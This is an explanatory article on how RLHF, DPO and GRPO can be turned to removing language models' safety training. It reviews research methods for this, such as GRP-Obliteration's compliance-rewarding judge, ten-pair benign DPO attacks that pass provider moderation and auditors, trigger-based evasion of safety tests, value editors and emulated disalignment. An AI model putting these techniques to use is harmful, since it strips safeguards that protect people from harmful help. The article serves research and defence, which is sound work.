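# Dual use of alignment training methods for building adversarial AI

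## How preference training works and why it can serve any goal

Preference training is a family of methods that change how a language model behaves by training it on judgments of which of its answers are better. Companies use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and declines requests for help with weapons, fraud or abuse. The oldest version for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimization (DPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) came later and need fewer components. In all of them the judgments are an input, and the mathematics is the same whichever answers the judge prefers. The methods are dual-use because someone who supplies different judgments gets a different model from the same procedure.

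An adversary here is a model that complies with harmful requests, attacks other models, manipulates people or enforces censorship. The term also covers anyone who builds such a model.

How much the builder can do depends on access. Someone who holds a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts) can train it on their own hardware for any objective, with any judge, without anyone else having to know. Developers of open-weight models publish their weights for download. Other companies keep the weights and sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer supplies the data, the company trains the model on its own machines, and the customer gets to use the result. The company can then read the data, test the new model and close the account. Such a service can still give the customer a lot of control over training. Thinking Machines' *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*,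 a tutorial for users of the company's Tinker service, covers the whole pipeline: imitating human-written answers, training a separate preference model, and reinforcement learning against that model's scores. A customer who trains the preference model also decides which answers it scores highly.

### From text prediction to refusal

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the tokens so far. Pretraining adjusts the parameters until real text gets high probability under

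$$P(x) = \prod_{t} P(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. Nathan Lambert, in *Lecture 1*, of an online course on RLHF, puts the usual quantity of text at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. The product is a base model, and it continues text without any particular notion of answering a question. Lambert's example is the fragment "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B supplies George W. Bush and then carries on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, as if filling in a list. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training for conversation, names Bush, gives the dates of the two terms and stops.

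Base models imitate internet text, including the bad parts. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) lists falsehoods, offensive comments, personal information and buggy code among the content these models reproduce. An assistant learns most of what it knows about poisons or phishing during pretraining, before developers train it to refuse harmful requests.

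Next comes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. If some of those examples are refusals of harmful requests, this serves as crude refusal training. But Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) explain in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* that imitation works token by token, whereas safety and helpfulness are properties of a whole response. Preference training scores whole responses. To teach refusal this way, developers collect comparisons that rank declining a harmful request above complying with it, and others that rank a useful answer to an ordinary question above a useless one.

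Much of today's preference feedback comes from other models rather than people. Srivastava and Aggarwal single out Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own outputs against a written set of principles, as particularly effective for harmlessness. The values are set out in those principles, which are in ordinary prose that anyone running the procedure can rewrite.

### The reward model and the RLHF objective

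RLHF first turns judgments into a number. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, who were the first to apply the method to language models, showed labellers a prompt with four continuations and asked for the best. Most later work uses two. The standard assumption about such choices, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of answer $y_w$ beating answer $y_l$ on prompt $x$ equals

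$$\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the recorded choices come out as probable as possible.

The reward model learns what the labellers actually picked, which may not be what the developers wanted. For a summarisation task, Ziegler and colleagues told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. Nobody had chosen copying as a goal, but the resulting model copied whole sentences from its source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% and 84% of cases respectively, although the researchers thought the human summaries were better. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019)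 suggests that this happened because labellers want to work quickly, and checking whether a summary copies is quick.

The second stage trains the language model to score well. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the model under training, $D$ is the collection of prompts, and the first term is the average reward of the answers $\pi$ gives to them. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, usually of the model after supervised fine-tuning. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, averages the logarithm of $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the answers that $\pi$ produces. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as $\pi$ favours answers that are improbable under the reference. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the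 strength of the penalty for diverging from the reference.

Without the KL penalty, the model stops producing coherent text. When Ziegler and colleagues left it out while training against an automatic sentiment score, the model gave nearly the same string of repeated adverbs and exclamation marks for every prompt. The sentiment classifier rated this gibberish 99.97% positive. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) gives the usual reasons for including the penalty: it stabilises training, preserves fluency and discourages reward hacking, which is getting high scores by exploiting faults in the reward.

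The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

The optimal policy gives each answer the reference model's probability multiplied by the exponential of reward over $\beta$, then divided by $Z(x)$, the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. This distribution is optimal because, up to a constant, the objective equals minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and this distribution, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two distributions are the same. If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by $\beta$, the one with the higher reward ends up about 2.7 times as likely. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) interprets this as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence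 that updates it.

This formula is the most informative part of the theory for understanding misuse, because it holds for any reward function $r$ that keeps $Z(x)$ finite. The reward does not have to favor kind, true or legal responses, and every such $r$ has a corresponding optimal model.

The formula also limits what preference training can do. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert calls the optimum a "reward-tilted reference" and notes that it stays within the reference's support, so an answer with zero probability under the reference keeps zero probability. Preference training of this kind draws out what a model can already produce, and an adversary who wants knowledge the model never had must get it some other way. The formula also limits defenders. Because an exponential is never zero, safety training under a KL penalty makes harmful answers that the reference could give less likely but does not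 eliminate them. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs* makes this point directly about bad outputs.

Real models follow the formula only roughly. Ziegler and colleagues measured a significant gap from the optimum after training on two million continuations, though longer training mostly closed it. Lambert reports that recent recipes for training agents, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, drop the penalty that keeps the model close to the reference, so the exact solution no longer applies. Even without the penalty, reinforcement learning tends to end near its starting point because the model learns from its own samples.

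### DPO and a swapped label

RLHF needs a reward model and then a reinforcement learning run, and both are fiddly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip them by solving the formula above for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The awkward term is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible answer. The Bradley–Terry model, however, uses only the difference between two rewards on the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels. Write $h(y)$ for the logarithm of $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$. This log-ratio measures how much more likely an answer has become than it was under the reference. What remains is a loss that one can compute directly from a pair of answers:

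$$L = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big).$$

The preferred answer is $y_w$ and the rejected one is $y_l$. The quantity inside $\sigma$ is the margin.

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and, partway through training, the preferred answer has a log-ratio of 2 and the rejected one a log-ratio of −1. The preferred answer is now about 7.4 times as likely as under the reference model, and the rejected one about 0.37 times as likely. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3. The logistic function converts this to 0.574, the implied probability that the preferred answer wins, and the loss is −log 0.574, or about 0.55. The update raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with a weight of 1 − 0.574 = 0.426.

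If the labels are swapped and nothing else changes, the margin becomes −0.3 and the loss about 0.85. The update now raises the probability of the answer that the original labeller rejected and lowers the probability of the one the labeller preferred. The weight on the update is 0.574 instead of 0.426, which makes the reversed push about a third stronger. DPO gives more weight to pairs that the model ranks more wrongly, and a model that has partly learned the original ranking is wrong by the new labels. The two updates are equal and opposite only at the very start of training, when both log-ratios are zero and the loss is 0.69 either way.

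The DPO loss depends only on the margin between the two log-ratios, so log-ratios of −1 and −4 give the same scaled margin of 0.3 and the same loss of 0.55, even though both answers have become less likely than before training. Lambert's *Lecture 6* shows this happening in a real run, where the margin widens while the preferred answer's probability drifts down. The lost probability has to go to answers that no labeller compared, which is a problem for anyone using DPO, whatever their goal.

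Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, DPO can represent every class of reward functions consistent with the preference model. They meant this to show that the simpler method loses no generality. It also means that DPO, like RLHF, works the same way whatever behaviour the labels favour.

### GRPO and the relative score

GRPO comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where its purpose was to improve a 7-billion-parameter model at mathematics. (That model went on to score 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, so the method's origins had little to do with safety.) Earlier reinforcement learning for language models used a second network, often as large as the first, to estimate how good an answer one should expect. GRPO replaces that network with a comparison. The model writes several answers to one prompt, a reward model or other judge scores them, and each answer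 $i$ gets an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

where $r_i$ is its score, $G$ is the number of answers in the group, and mean and std are the group's average and standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. In *DeepSeekMath* a KL penalty sits in the objective as a separate term.

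Suppose a judge gives four answers the scores 9, 5, 5 and 1. The advantages are about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Scores of 90, 50, 50 and 10 would give the same advantages, since dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. A judge with opposite tastes who scores the answers 1, 5, 5 and 9 produces the same advantages with the signs reversed, and the training code processes them in the same way.

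If all the scores in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes almost nothing to training. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that this holds however many of the answers were wrong. If a model refuses in every sample, for example, a judge that rewards compliance provides almost no training signal. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) observes that near-unanimous groups have inflated advantages because their standard deviation is small. One success among eight attempts gets an advantage of about 2.6, whereas a success in an evenly split group gets 1.

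### Negating a reward and rewriting it

Negating an assistant's existing reward mostly doesn't give an adversary what they want, because the reward model scores many things at once. The reward is roughly $r = q + s$, where $q$ is quality (fluency, relevance, accuracy) and $s$ is safety. Negation gives $-q - s$, which favours harmful answers but also penalises fluency and relevance. The useful reward for misuse is closer to $q - s$, which someone has to write separately because flipping the sign of the total can't produce it.

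A toy case with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Say a harmful request has three possible answers. The original reward gives a polite refusal 2, competent compliance −1 and off-topic abuse −3. The rewritten reward gives them −2, 2 and −3. With $\beta = 1$, the formula for the optimum yields these probabilities, rounded:

| Answer | Reference model | Original reward negated | Reward rewritten |
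|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 90% | 10% | 25% |
| Competent compliance | 5% | 11% | 75% |
| Off-topic abuse | 5% | 80% | 0.5% |

Negating the reward does break the refusals, but it mostly replaces them with nonsense. It would do similar damage on ordinary questions, where the most helpful answer would score worst. The KL penalty reduces this damage by keeping the model's output close to natural text, but the negated reward still doesn't favor useful answers.

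The same distinction applies to labels. Swapping every label in a preference dataset amounts to negating the reward, because the chance that $y_l$ beats $y_w$ under $r$ is the chance that $y_w$ beats $y_l$ under $-r$. Swapping only the labels that concern harm is closer to rewriting the reward. In *One Goal, Many Challenges*, Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues (2025) tested a defence against biased annotators by flipping labels on pairs about harmfulness but not helpfulness. With DPO on Llama-2-7B, the harmfulness score from a separate reward model rose from 3.51 to 3.67 as the flipped share went from 5% to 15%. Because the change is small and the scale is arbitrary, this is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

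### The sign error of 2019

In one well-known case, a sign error seemed to be enough to reverse the goal of training. Ziegler and colleagues were training the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 to continue stories in a positive tone when a code change flipped the sign of the reward. By their account, a reversed reward normally produces gibberish, but the bug also reversed the KL penalty, so the model kept writing natural language while it was trained to get the lowest possible ratings. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text very low, even if it was cheerful, and the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even from innocuous openings. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem after it had finished.

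In *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, the pseudonymous Writer plausibly explains how two flipped signs could still produce fluent text, though OpenAI never published the exact details. The correct total is $r - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$. Flipping the inner sign gives $r + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$, which would reward drifting away from natural language. Flipping the sign of the whole expression as well gives $-r - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$, which penalises drift again but reverses the reward. Writer adds that the labellers' disapproval would have made things worse, because each low rating taught the reward model more precisely what to avoid, and the bug turned that into a target. Consistent with this account, the researchers suggested a mechanism that would let any labeller halt training, like the cord on Toyota's assembly lines.

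The episode is evidence that preference training with a reversed reward will optimise towards what its judges most dislike, and still produce fluent text. It is weaker evidence that reversing a modern assistant's reward would yield a capable adversary, which researchers have since tested on current models. Ziegler and colleagues had asked labellers to judge style and relied on the KL term for coherence and topicality. In the notation above, their reward contained very little $q$, so negating it did little harm to the prose, whereas an assistant's reward model contains a great deal of $q$. Even in this favourable case, the model wrote about one subject whatever the prompt, which is of little use to someone who wants help with a particular fraud or an attack on a particular system. That person would need a judge that rewards answers to the request.

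## Removing refusals by changing what is rewarded

In February 2026, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues at Microsoft built a judge of that kind and used it to train refusals out of fifteen open-weight models (*GRP-Obliteration*, 2026). They call this unalignment, meaning that the model keeps its knowledge and fluency but stops declining harmful requests. They trained the models with GRPO, an algorithm that other groups use to make models safer. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026), for example, adapts it to make reasoning models safer without making them refuse harmless questions.

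### A judge that rewards compliance

The target model writes several answers to a harmful request. A second language model scores each answer on how directly it addresses the request, how harmful it is and how much usable detail it gives. GRPO then reinforces the higher-scoring answers, while a KL penalty protects the model's other abilities. The method needs no harmful answers from outside, because the target model writes them all.

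The judge's score multiplies relevance by the other two criteria, so an answer that ignores the request scores close to zero however harmful or detailed it is. If the score added the three together, abuse unrelated to the request would still receive points for harm, and a long lecture on why fraud is illegal would receive points for detail. A model could then score fairly well without helping anyone. Multiplication deals with the off-topic abuse that received 80% of the probability in the toy example of a negated reward.

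The graded score also provides a training signal when the target refuses nearly every time, because a hesitant partial answer can score higher than a flat refusal even if neither is much use to an attacker. Defenders face the same lack of signal when the sampled answers barely differ in safety, a problem that *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* calls advantage collapse.

### How well it worked

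The fifteen models had 7 to 20 billion parameters and came from the GPT-OSS, DeepSeek, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Qwen families. The harmful requests came from five safety tests. Six utility tests covered general knowledge, common sense, school mathematics, truthfulness and following instructions. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the model complied with, as judged by each test's evaluator. Russinovich and colleagues multiplied this rate by the fraction of the original model's utility that remained, so that a method could not score well if it made the model useless.

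GRP-Obliteration averaged 81% on this combined score, and a version trained on only one prompt averaged 79%. Removing a refusal direction, the component of a model's internal activity that leads it to refuse, averaged 69%. Pruning safety-related parameters averaged 58%.

The single-prompt result is more surprising, because training on one prompt about a fairly mild kind of harm also increased compliance with requests about violence, crime and other subjects the prompt did not cover. On Sorry-Bench, a test with 44 categories of harmful request, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B went from complying with 13% of requests to complying with 93%. On StrongREJECT, whose evaluator gives graded scores for compliance, the same model went from almost zero to 46%. Because the two results differ so much, a single attack success rate is not a reliable measure of the share of requests that get a useful answer.

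GRP-Obliteration's lead over the refusal-direction method is less solid than the averages suggest. For that comparison, the team downloaded modified models published by others, and the four Ministral versions had lost most of their arithmetic ability. One fell from 85% to under 2% on school word problems. Across the other eleven models, the gap in the published scores is about four points instead of twelve, and on the four Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 models the refusal-direction method did about as well or better. The pruning average covers only ten models because the available code did not support the rest.

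The same broken Ministral model scored 0% on Sorry-Bench and 90% on AdvBench, another safety test. A model that can barely do arithmetic is unlikely to give competent help with 90% of harmful requests, so AdvBench's evaluator was probably counting damaged text as harmful. Multiplying by utility is meant to catch this kind of error, and it does here, but only on average. Averages also hide some of the capability that models lose under GRP-Obliteration. After training on the single prompt, Qwen3-14B dropped from 92% to 71% on word problems, and a DeepSeek model based on Llama dropped from 59% to 25% on following instructions.

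### Does the model still see the harm?

Russinovich and colleagues tested whether training had only suppressed refusals or had also changed how the model assesses harm. They asked Gemma3-12B to rate the harmfulness of 100 Sorry-Bench requests from 0 to 9, before and after unalignment with the single prompt. They calculated each rating as the average of the ten possible digits, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. The mean rating fell from 7.97 to 5.96. Ratings fell for 93% of the requests and rose for 3%.

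They interpret this as a change in the model's general notion of harm. That may be right, but the retrained model produces the ratings itself, so training that discourages caution could lower them without changing what the model represents internally. The 5.96 rating is also still well above the middle of the scale. The unaligned model complied with these requests even though it still rated most of them as fairly harmful.

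The team also tried the method on a safety-tuned version of the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1. Training on sexual prompts raised the share of harmful images for such prompts from 56% to nearly 90%, but the increases for violent and disturbing prompts were smaller and less consistent. The team suggests this is because a language model has already learned most of what it refuses to say, whereas an image model may never have learned some of the forbidden content. This fits the theoretical point that preference training brings out what a model can already produce.

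### Ten harmless pairs and a commercial service

GRP-Obliteration requires control of the reward, which an attacker has with open weights or with a service that sells reinforcement learning. Yoon, Jeung and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs*, studied an attacker with less control, an ordinary customer of OpenAI's fine-tuning service who can submit data but never sees the weights. They submitted ten preference pairs, the fewest the service accepted. The pairs contained no harmful requests, harmful answers or hidden code, and resembled what a business might submit if its assistant kept refusing reasonable questions.

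Yoon and colleagues measured the effect by giving each model 300 harmful instructions, sampling five answers to each instruction, and having another model judge the answers. The "before" figures below are calculated from the increases they report.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Cost of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 12% | 59% | $1.70 |
| GPT-4.1 | about 7% | 70% | $1.70 |
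| GPT-4.1-mini | about 10% | 55% | $0.30 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | about 6% | 82% | $0.10 |

The models mostly kept their abilities. GPT-4o's score rose from 86% to 92% on school word problems but fell from 91% to 82% on following instructions.

Training on harmless data can remove refusals of harmful requests because models seem to use much the same internal mechanism to refuse harmless and harmful requests. When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, its refusals of harmful requests became steadily less likely as the training loss fell, even though the training data contained no such requests.

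An honest customer who wants fewer wrong refusals can cause the same damage by accident. Yoon and colleagues took 250 safe questions that sound dangerous and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the ones it wrongly refused. Wrong refusals fell from 8.8% to 0.4%, but the attack success rate on harmful requests rose from 11% to 87%. A customer who tested only for wrong refusals would have missed that increase.

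### What a provider can check

A provider can catch many malicious customers by screening their training data. Microsoft's documentation for its Azure service describes a screen that fails a training job when the data contain harmful material above a set severity. This works against someone who uploads bomb-making instructions, but not against an attack that uses harmless data. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of the examples from Yoon and colleagues, nor any from four earlier attacks built on harmless data.

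Five stronger language models then checked the data, with instructions to look for hidden intent. These auditors did much better on the older attacks. They flagged two of these attacks nearly every time, because the attacks relied on odd personas or contrived answer patterns, and flagged a third in 62% to 100% of checks, depending on the auditor. Four of the five auditors found nothing in the new pairs, and the fifth flagged them 8% of the time. Better auditors may not help much, because the new pairs match a legitimate customer's data, so an auditor strict enough to reject them would also reject legitimate customers.

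A provider can instead test the tuned model. This suits the problem better because these pairs do broad damage, which a modest set of harmful questions ought to reveal. Azure runs such a test before a customer can deploy a tuned model. According to *Safety checks*, a page of OpenAI's developer documentation, OpenAI also tests all fine-tuned models. Yoon and colleagues could still query their tuned models, so OpenAI's checks either missed the change or allowed it. On the GPT-4.1 models, OpenAI did consistently block jobs that used an older ten-example attack from *Attack via Overfitting* (Xie, Song and Luo, 2025). Yoon and colleagues guess that the company had learned to recognise the pattern.

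*Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) points out that an attacker can evade tests of the finished model by training it to misbehave only when a prompt contains a trigger that the attacker knows. Strict tests can also reject honest customers' models. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a user training GPT-4.1-mini to plan data analyses reported that it had begun to fail OpenAI's safety tests on a dataset that had passed before. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again.

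Providers can also mix safety examples into the customer's training data. In *GR-SAP* (2026), models became steadily more harmful while learning ordinary tasks such as mathematics, and adding safety data that the researchers had generated largely prevented this. The result is promising for preventing accidental damage, but it is weaker evidence that the method would work against a customer who deliberately submits preferences that conflict with the safety examples.

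The last layer of defense is a filter on the running model. A separate classifier can read each answer and block harmful ones, whatever fine-tuning has done to the model. Yoon and colleagues recommend such filters as a backstop, but note that they add cost and that attackers can look for ways around them. Filters protect hosted models better than open-weight ones, because customers cannot remove the filter from a hosted model, while anyone running an open-weight model can leave it out.

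The remaining option is to limit who may fine-tune at all. OpenAI closed its self-service fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and will accept no new jobs from anyone after January 6, 2027, though it did not cite safety as the reason in its notice. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, along with their fine-tuned versions, will shut down eight days later. Commercial fine-tuning continues elsewhere. Microsoft advertised its Foundry platform as the place to keep tuning GPT-4o once OpenAI stopped, and other companies sell reinforcement learning as a service.

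### Which method breaks a model, and which repairs it

No provider oversees the use of an open-weight model, and people can share modified copies. A company that picks up such a copy may want to restore its safety training before using it. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six fine-tuning methods for both removing and restoring safety training, on versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral, GLM-4 and Gemma 2 with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Four of the methods were forms of supervised fine-tuning that adjust a small number of added parameters; the best known is LoRA. The other two were DPO and odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO). ORPO trains the model to imitate the preferred answer, with an added term that raises that answer's odds relative to the rejected one, and it needs no reference model.

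ORPO removed safety training most effectively, with the highest unsafety scores on 1,900 unsafe questions. Three language models voted on whether each answer was safe. ORPO was also the only method that worked on Gemma 2, and it lowered average utility over four tests only from 74.7 to 73.6. LoRA needed the least data, and 13 examples were enough to compromise every model except Gemma 2, but utility fell to 68.5. Zhang and colleagues attribute this drop mainly to slightly worse instruction following.

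They explain the difference between ORPO and DPO by what each objective rewards. DPO rewards a wider margin between two answers, which training can achieve by making the refusal less likely without making the harmful answer much more likely. ORPO also has an imitation term that directly rewards making the harmful text more likely. They decoded Gemma 2's intermediate layers into words while it processed one unsafe question. The decoded words pointed towards an apology in the original model, something noncommittal after DPO, and explicitly harmful words after ORPO. These results fit the explanation, but a single question can't establish that it holds in general.

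DPO was usually the strongest method for restoring safety. On copies of Llama 3.1 that had been compromised with ORPO, it lowered the unsafety score by 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1, twice as much as ORPO did. It also reduced utility by 4 to 12 points, depending on how the model had lost its safety training. But DPO had no effect when LoRA had been used to remove the safety training, while most of the other methods lowered the score by about 0.3. A company that receives a model from a stranger usually won't know which method the stranger used.

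Most of the attacks on Gemma 2 failed, and when the researchers applied safety training to those copies anyway, the unsafety score often rose, by as much as 0.4. In a further experiment, they alternated attacks and safety training on Llama 3.1 for five rounds, using ORPO for both. Both became less effective as the rounds went on, and the model's utility declined modestly.

Results across these papers do not support a fixed ranking of algorithms. Gemma 2 resisted five of the six methods Zhang and colleagues tried, but GRP-Obliteration raised the same 9-billion-parameter model's score on Sorry-Bench from 11% to 98%. DPO was far from the best attack in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, which used openly harmful data, but it was the best of the methods Yoon and colleagues compared using harmless data. The data and the reward seem to matter at least as much as the algorithm, and resistance to one method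 does not show that a model will resist another.

### What preference methods add to plain imitation

An attacker who only wants to stop refusals has little need for preference training. Preference methods are better at removing refusals than supervised fine-tuning, but supervised fine-tuning already makes this easy. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) described an experiment in which supervised fine-tuning on ten harmful examples overrode many of a model's guardrails, at a cost of $0.20 through OpenAI's service. Xie and colleagues later got a similar effect from supervised training on ten harmless examples.

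Reward-based methods add more when the attacker wants the model to remain capable. *Token Buncher* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on equal computing budgets. Models trained with reinforcement learning answered more harmful requests and lost 25% less performance on ordinary tasks. They also did 50% better on a test of complex harmful tasks requiring specialist knowledge and reasoning. *Bait* (2026), which studies such reinforcement learning for AI agents, lists four other recent papers that also found it more destructive than supervised fine-tuning. This is probably because supervised fine-tuning pulls a model towards the style and quality of somebody else's examples, which may be poor, whereas reinforcement learning selects among answers the model wrote itself.

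With reinforcement learning, the attacker also doesn't need to collect harmful answers. This matters little for crude requests, where examples are easy to find, but more for difficult tasks, where an expert would have to write a good example. The judge still has to recognise a good answer, and if it can't tell a working plan from a plausible one, it will reward plans that only seem plausible. The papers discussed here mostly measure whether an answer is harmful and on topic, which is weak evidence that following it would work.

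Existing defences were designed to counter training by imitation. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) describes a group of methods that harden a model before anyone else can fine-tune it. One of them, RepNoise, adds noise to the model's internal representations so that harmful information is harder to recover. Feng and colleagues found that RepNoise reduced their harm score by only 2.7% against reinforcement learning, while their own defence, TokenBuncher, reduced it by 52.4%. TokenBuncher trains the model to give nearly the same safe answer to every harmful request, so the attacker's algorithm has few differences to reward. An attacker can restore variety in the answers by starting with supervised fine-tuning, and for that case Feng and colleagues pair TokenBuncher with a second defence.

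Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, spread safety behaviour more widely through the network. This makes refusals harder to remove by deleting neurons, but their threat model explicitly excludes adversarial fine-tuning.

### From small open models to frontier systems

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with 20 billion parameters or fewer. It shows that a small amount of further training can undo the safety training of such models, across several developers and many kinds of harm. It does not show how much harm the retrained models could do. A small model may comply with a request to explain a cyberattack but explain it badly, and such answers count as successes in an attack success rate of 90%.

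Larger models might have more thorough safety training that is harder to undo, but they would also give more dangerous help once it was undone. The commercial models in the study by Yoon and colleagues come closest to testing this, and they show no clear trend with size. The smallest, GPT-4.1-nano, was the most vulnerable, but GPT-4.1 was more vulnerable than GPT-4.1-mini. All four models belong to generations that OpenAI has been retiring. For three of them, OpenAI recommends a replacement from the GPT-6 series, which the experiments don't cover.

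A frontier model available only through an interface also has protections that none of the open-model experiments include, such as output filters, account bans and a company that can refuse the training job. The results therefore apply most directly to large models whose developers release the weights. Feng and colleagues note that when OpenAI published its gpt-oss models, it used reinforcement learning on them to find out how harmful someone else could make them.

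## Reversing alignment without retraining

GRP-Obliteration and the other fine-tuning attacks undo safety training with more training. An attacker can also skip the training and instead interfere with the model's internal workings or edit its input or output text. These attacks require few resources, and better alignment might make them more effective. In *The AI Alignment Paradox*, West and Aydin (2024) argue that the better developers align a model with their values, the easier they may make it for someone else to turn the model against those values.

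### The alignment paradox

West and Aydin start from the idea that a model can't learn what is good without learning what is bad. Alignment training teaches the model to separate this distinction from other differences between answers, such as topic, length and style. An attacker may then be able to reverse the distinction and leave the rest of the model's behaviour intact. Negating an assistant's whole reward fails as an attack because it penalises quality along with safety, but if West and Aydin are right, good alignment training already separates the two.

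They describe three places where an attacker could intervene. The first is the model's internal state. Each layer of the model represents the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. The activations just before a pro-Putin answer differ from those before a neutral answer by roughly the same offset, whatever the question. Adding this offset, known as a steering vector, should push the model towards pro-Putin answers, and subtracting it should push the model away from them. In a well-aligned model the two sets of activations are further apart, so the vector should capture the difference more accurately.

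Steering requires access to the model's activations. An attacker without this access can instead manipulate the input, for instance with a long conversation that coaxes the model into a malicious persona, or rewrite the model's finished answer.

A simpler worry is that a system that does what its user wants will also help a user with bad aims, even if no one reverses its alignment. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase this risk, although in principle some approaches need not. The paradox is a more specific claim about how easily an attacker can invert a model's values. West and Aydin's opinion piece illustrates this claim but does not test it.

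### Value editors

A value editor is a language model that rewrites another model's answers to fit different values and changes nothing else. In West and Aydin's example, a sentence saying that Putin initiated a military operation in Ukraine becomes one saying that Putin was provoked into it. An autocratic state that couldn't afford to train its own chatbot could put such an editor between its citizens and a foreign chatbot.

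To train the editor, the attacker needs many pairs of texts that differ only in their values. An aligned model will refuse to add propaganda to a neutral text, but it will readily remove propaganda from a slanted one. Either request produces the same kind of pair, so the attacker can use the pairs to train the editor to turn neutral text into slanted text. A better-aligned model should remove the slant more precisely and supply better training data. Its developer can't fix this with more alignment training, because the editor runs outside the model.

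West and Aydin show the asymmetry with a single pair of requests to ChatGPT. They didn't train an editor, so their claim that better alignment would produce a stronger one is untested. An editor can't restore an answer that the first model declined to give, which makes the idea far more useful for propaganda than for weapons design. An attacker with an open-weight model good enough to serve as the editor could often have it write the slanted text from scratch.

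### Emulated disalignment

The paradox has better experimental support where the attacker has both a base model and its safety-trained version. In *Emulated Disalignment*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) combined the predictions of such a pair to imitate a third model that nobody had trained.

The derivation treats the aligned model as the optimum of KL-penalised training from the base model and recovers its reward as DPO does. With $\beta$ folded into the reward and a term that is the same for every answer omitted, the reward is $r = \log\left(\pi_{\mathrm{align}}(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y\mid x)\right)$. This log-ratio is high for answers that safety training made more likely and low for those it suppressed. The team found that the log-ratio tended to score safe answers above harmful ones on a dataset of human preferences.

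An attacker would like a model trained on the opposite reward, $-\alpha r$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the reversal. Substituting this reward into the formula for the RLHF optimum gives

$$\pi_{\mathrm{reversed}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(-\alpha\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{align}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y\mid x)}\right) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y\mid x)^{1+\alpha}}{\pi_{\mathrm{align}}(y\mid x)^{\alpha}}.$$

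Both quantities on the right side of the formula come from existing models, so no training is needed. The formula is exact for whole answers, but models write one token at a time, so Zhou and colleagues apply it to each next token as an approximation.

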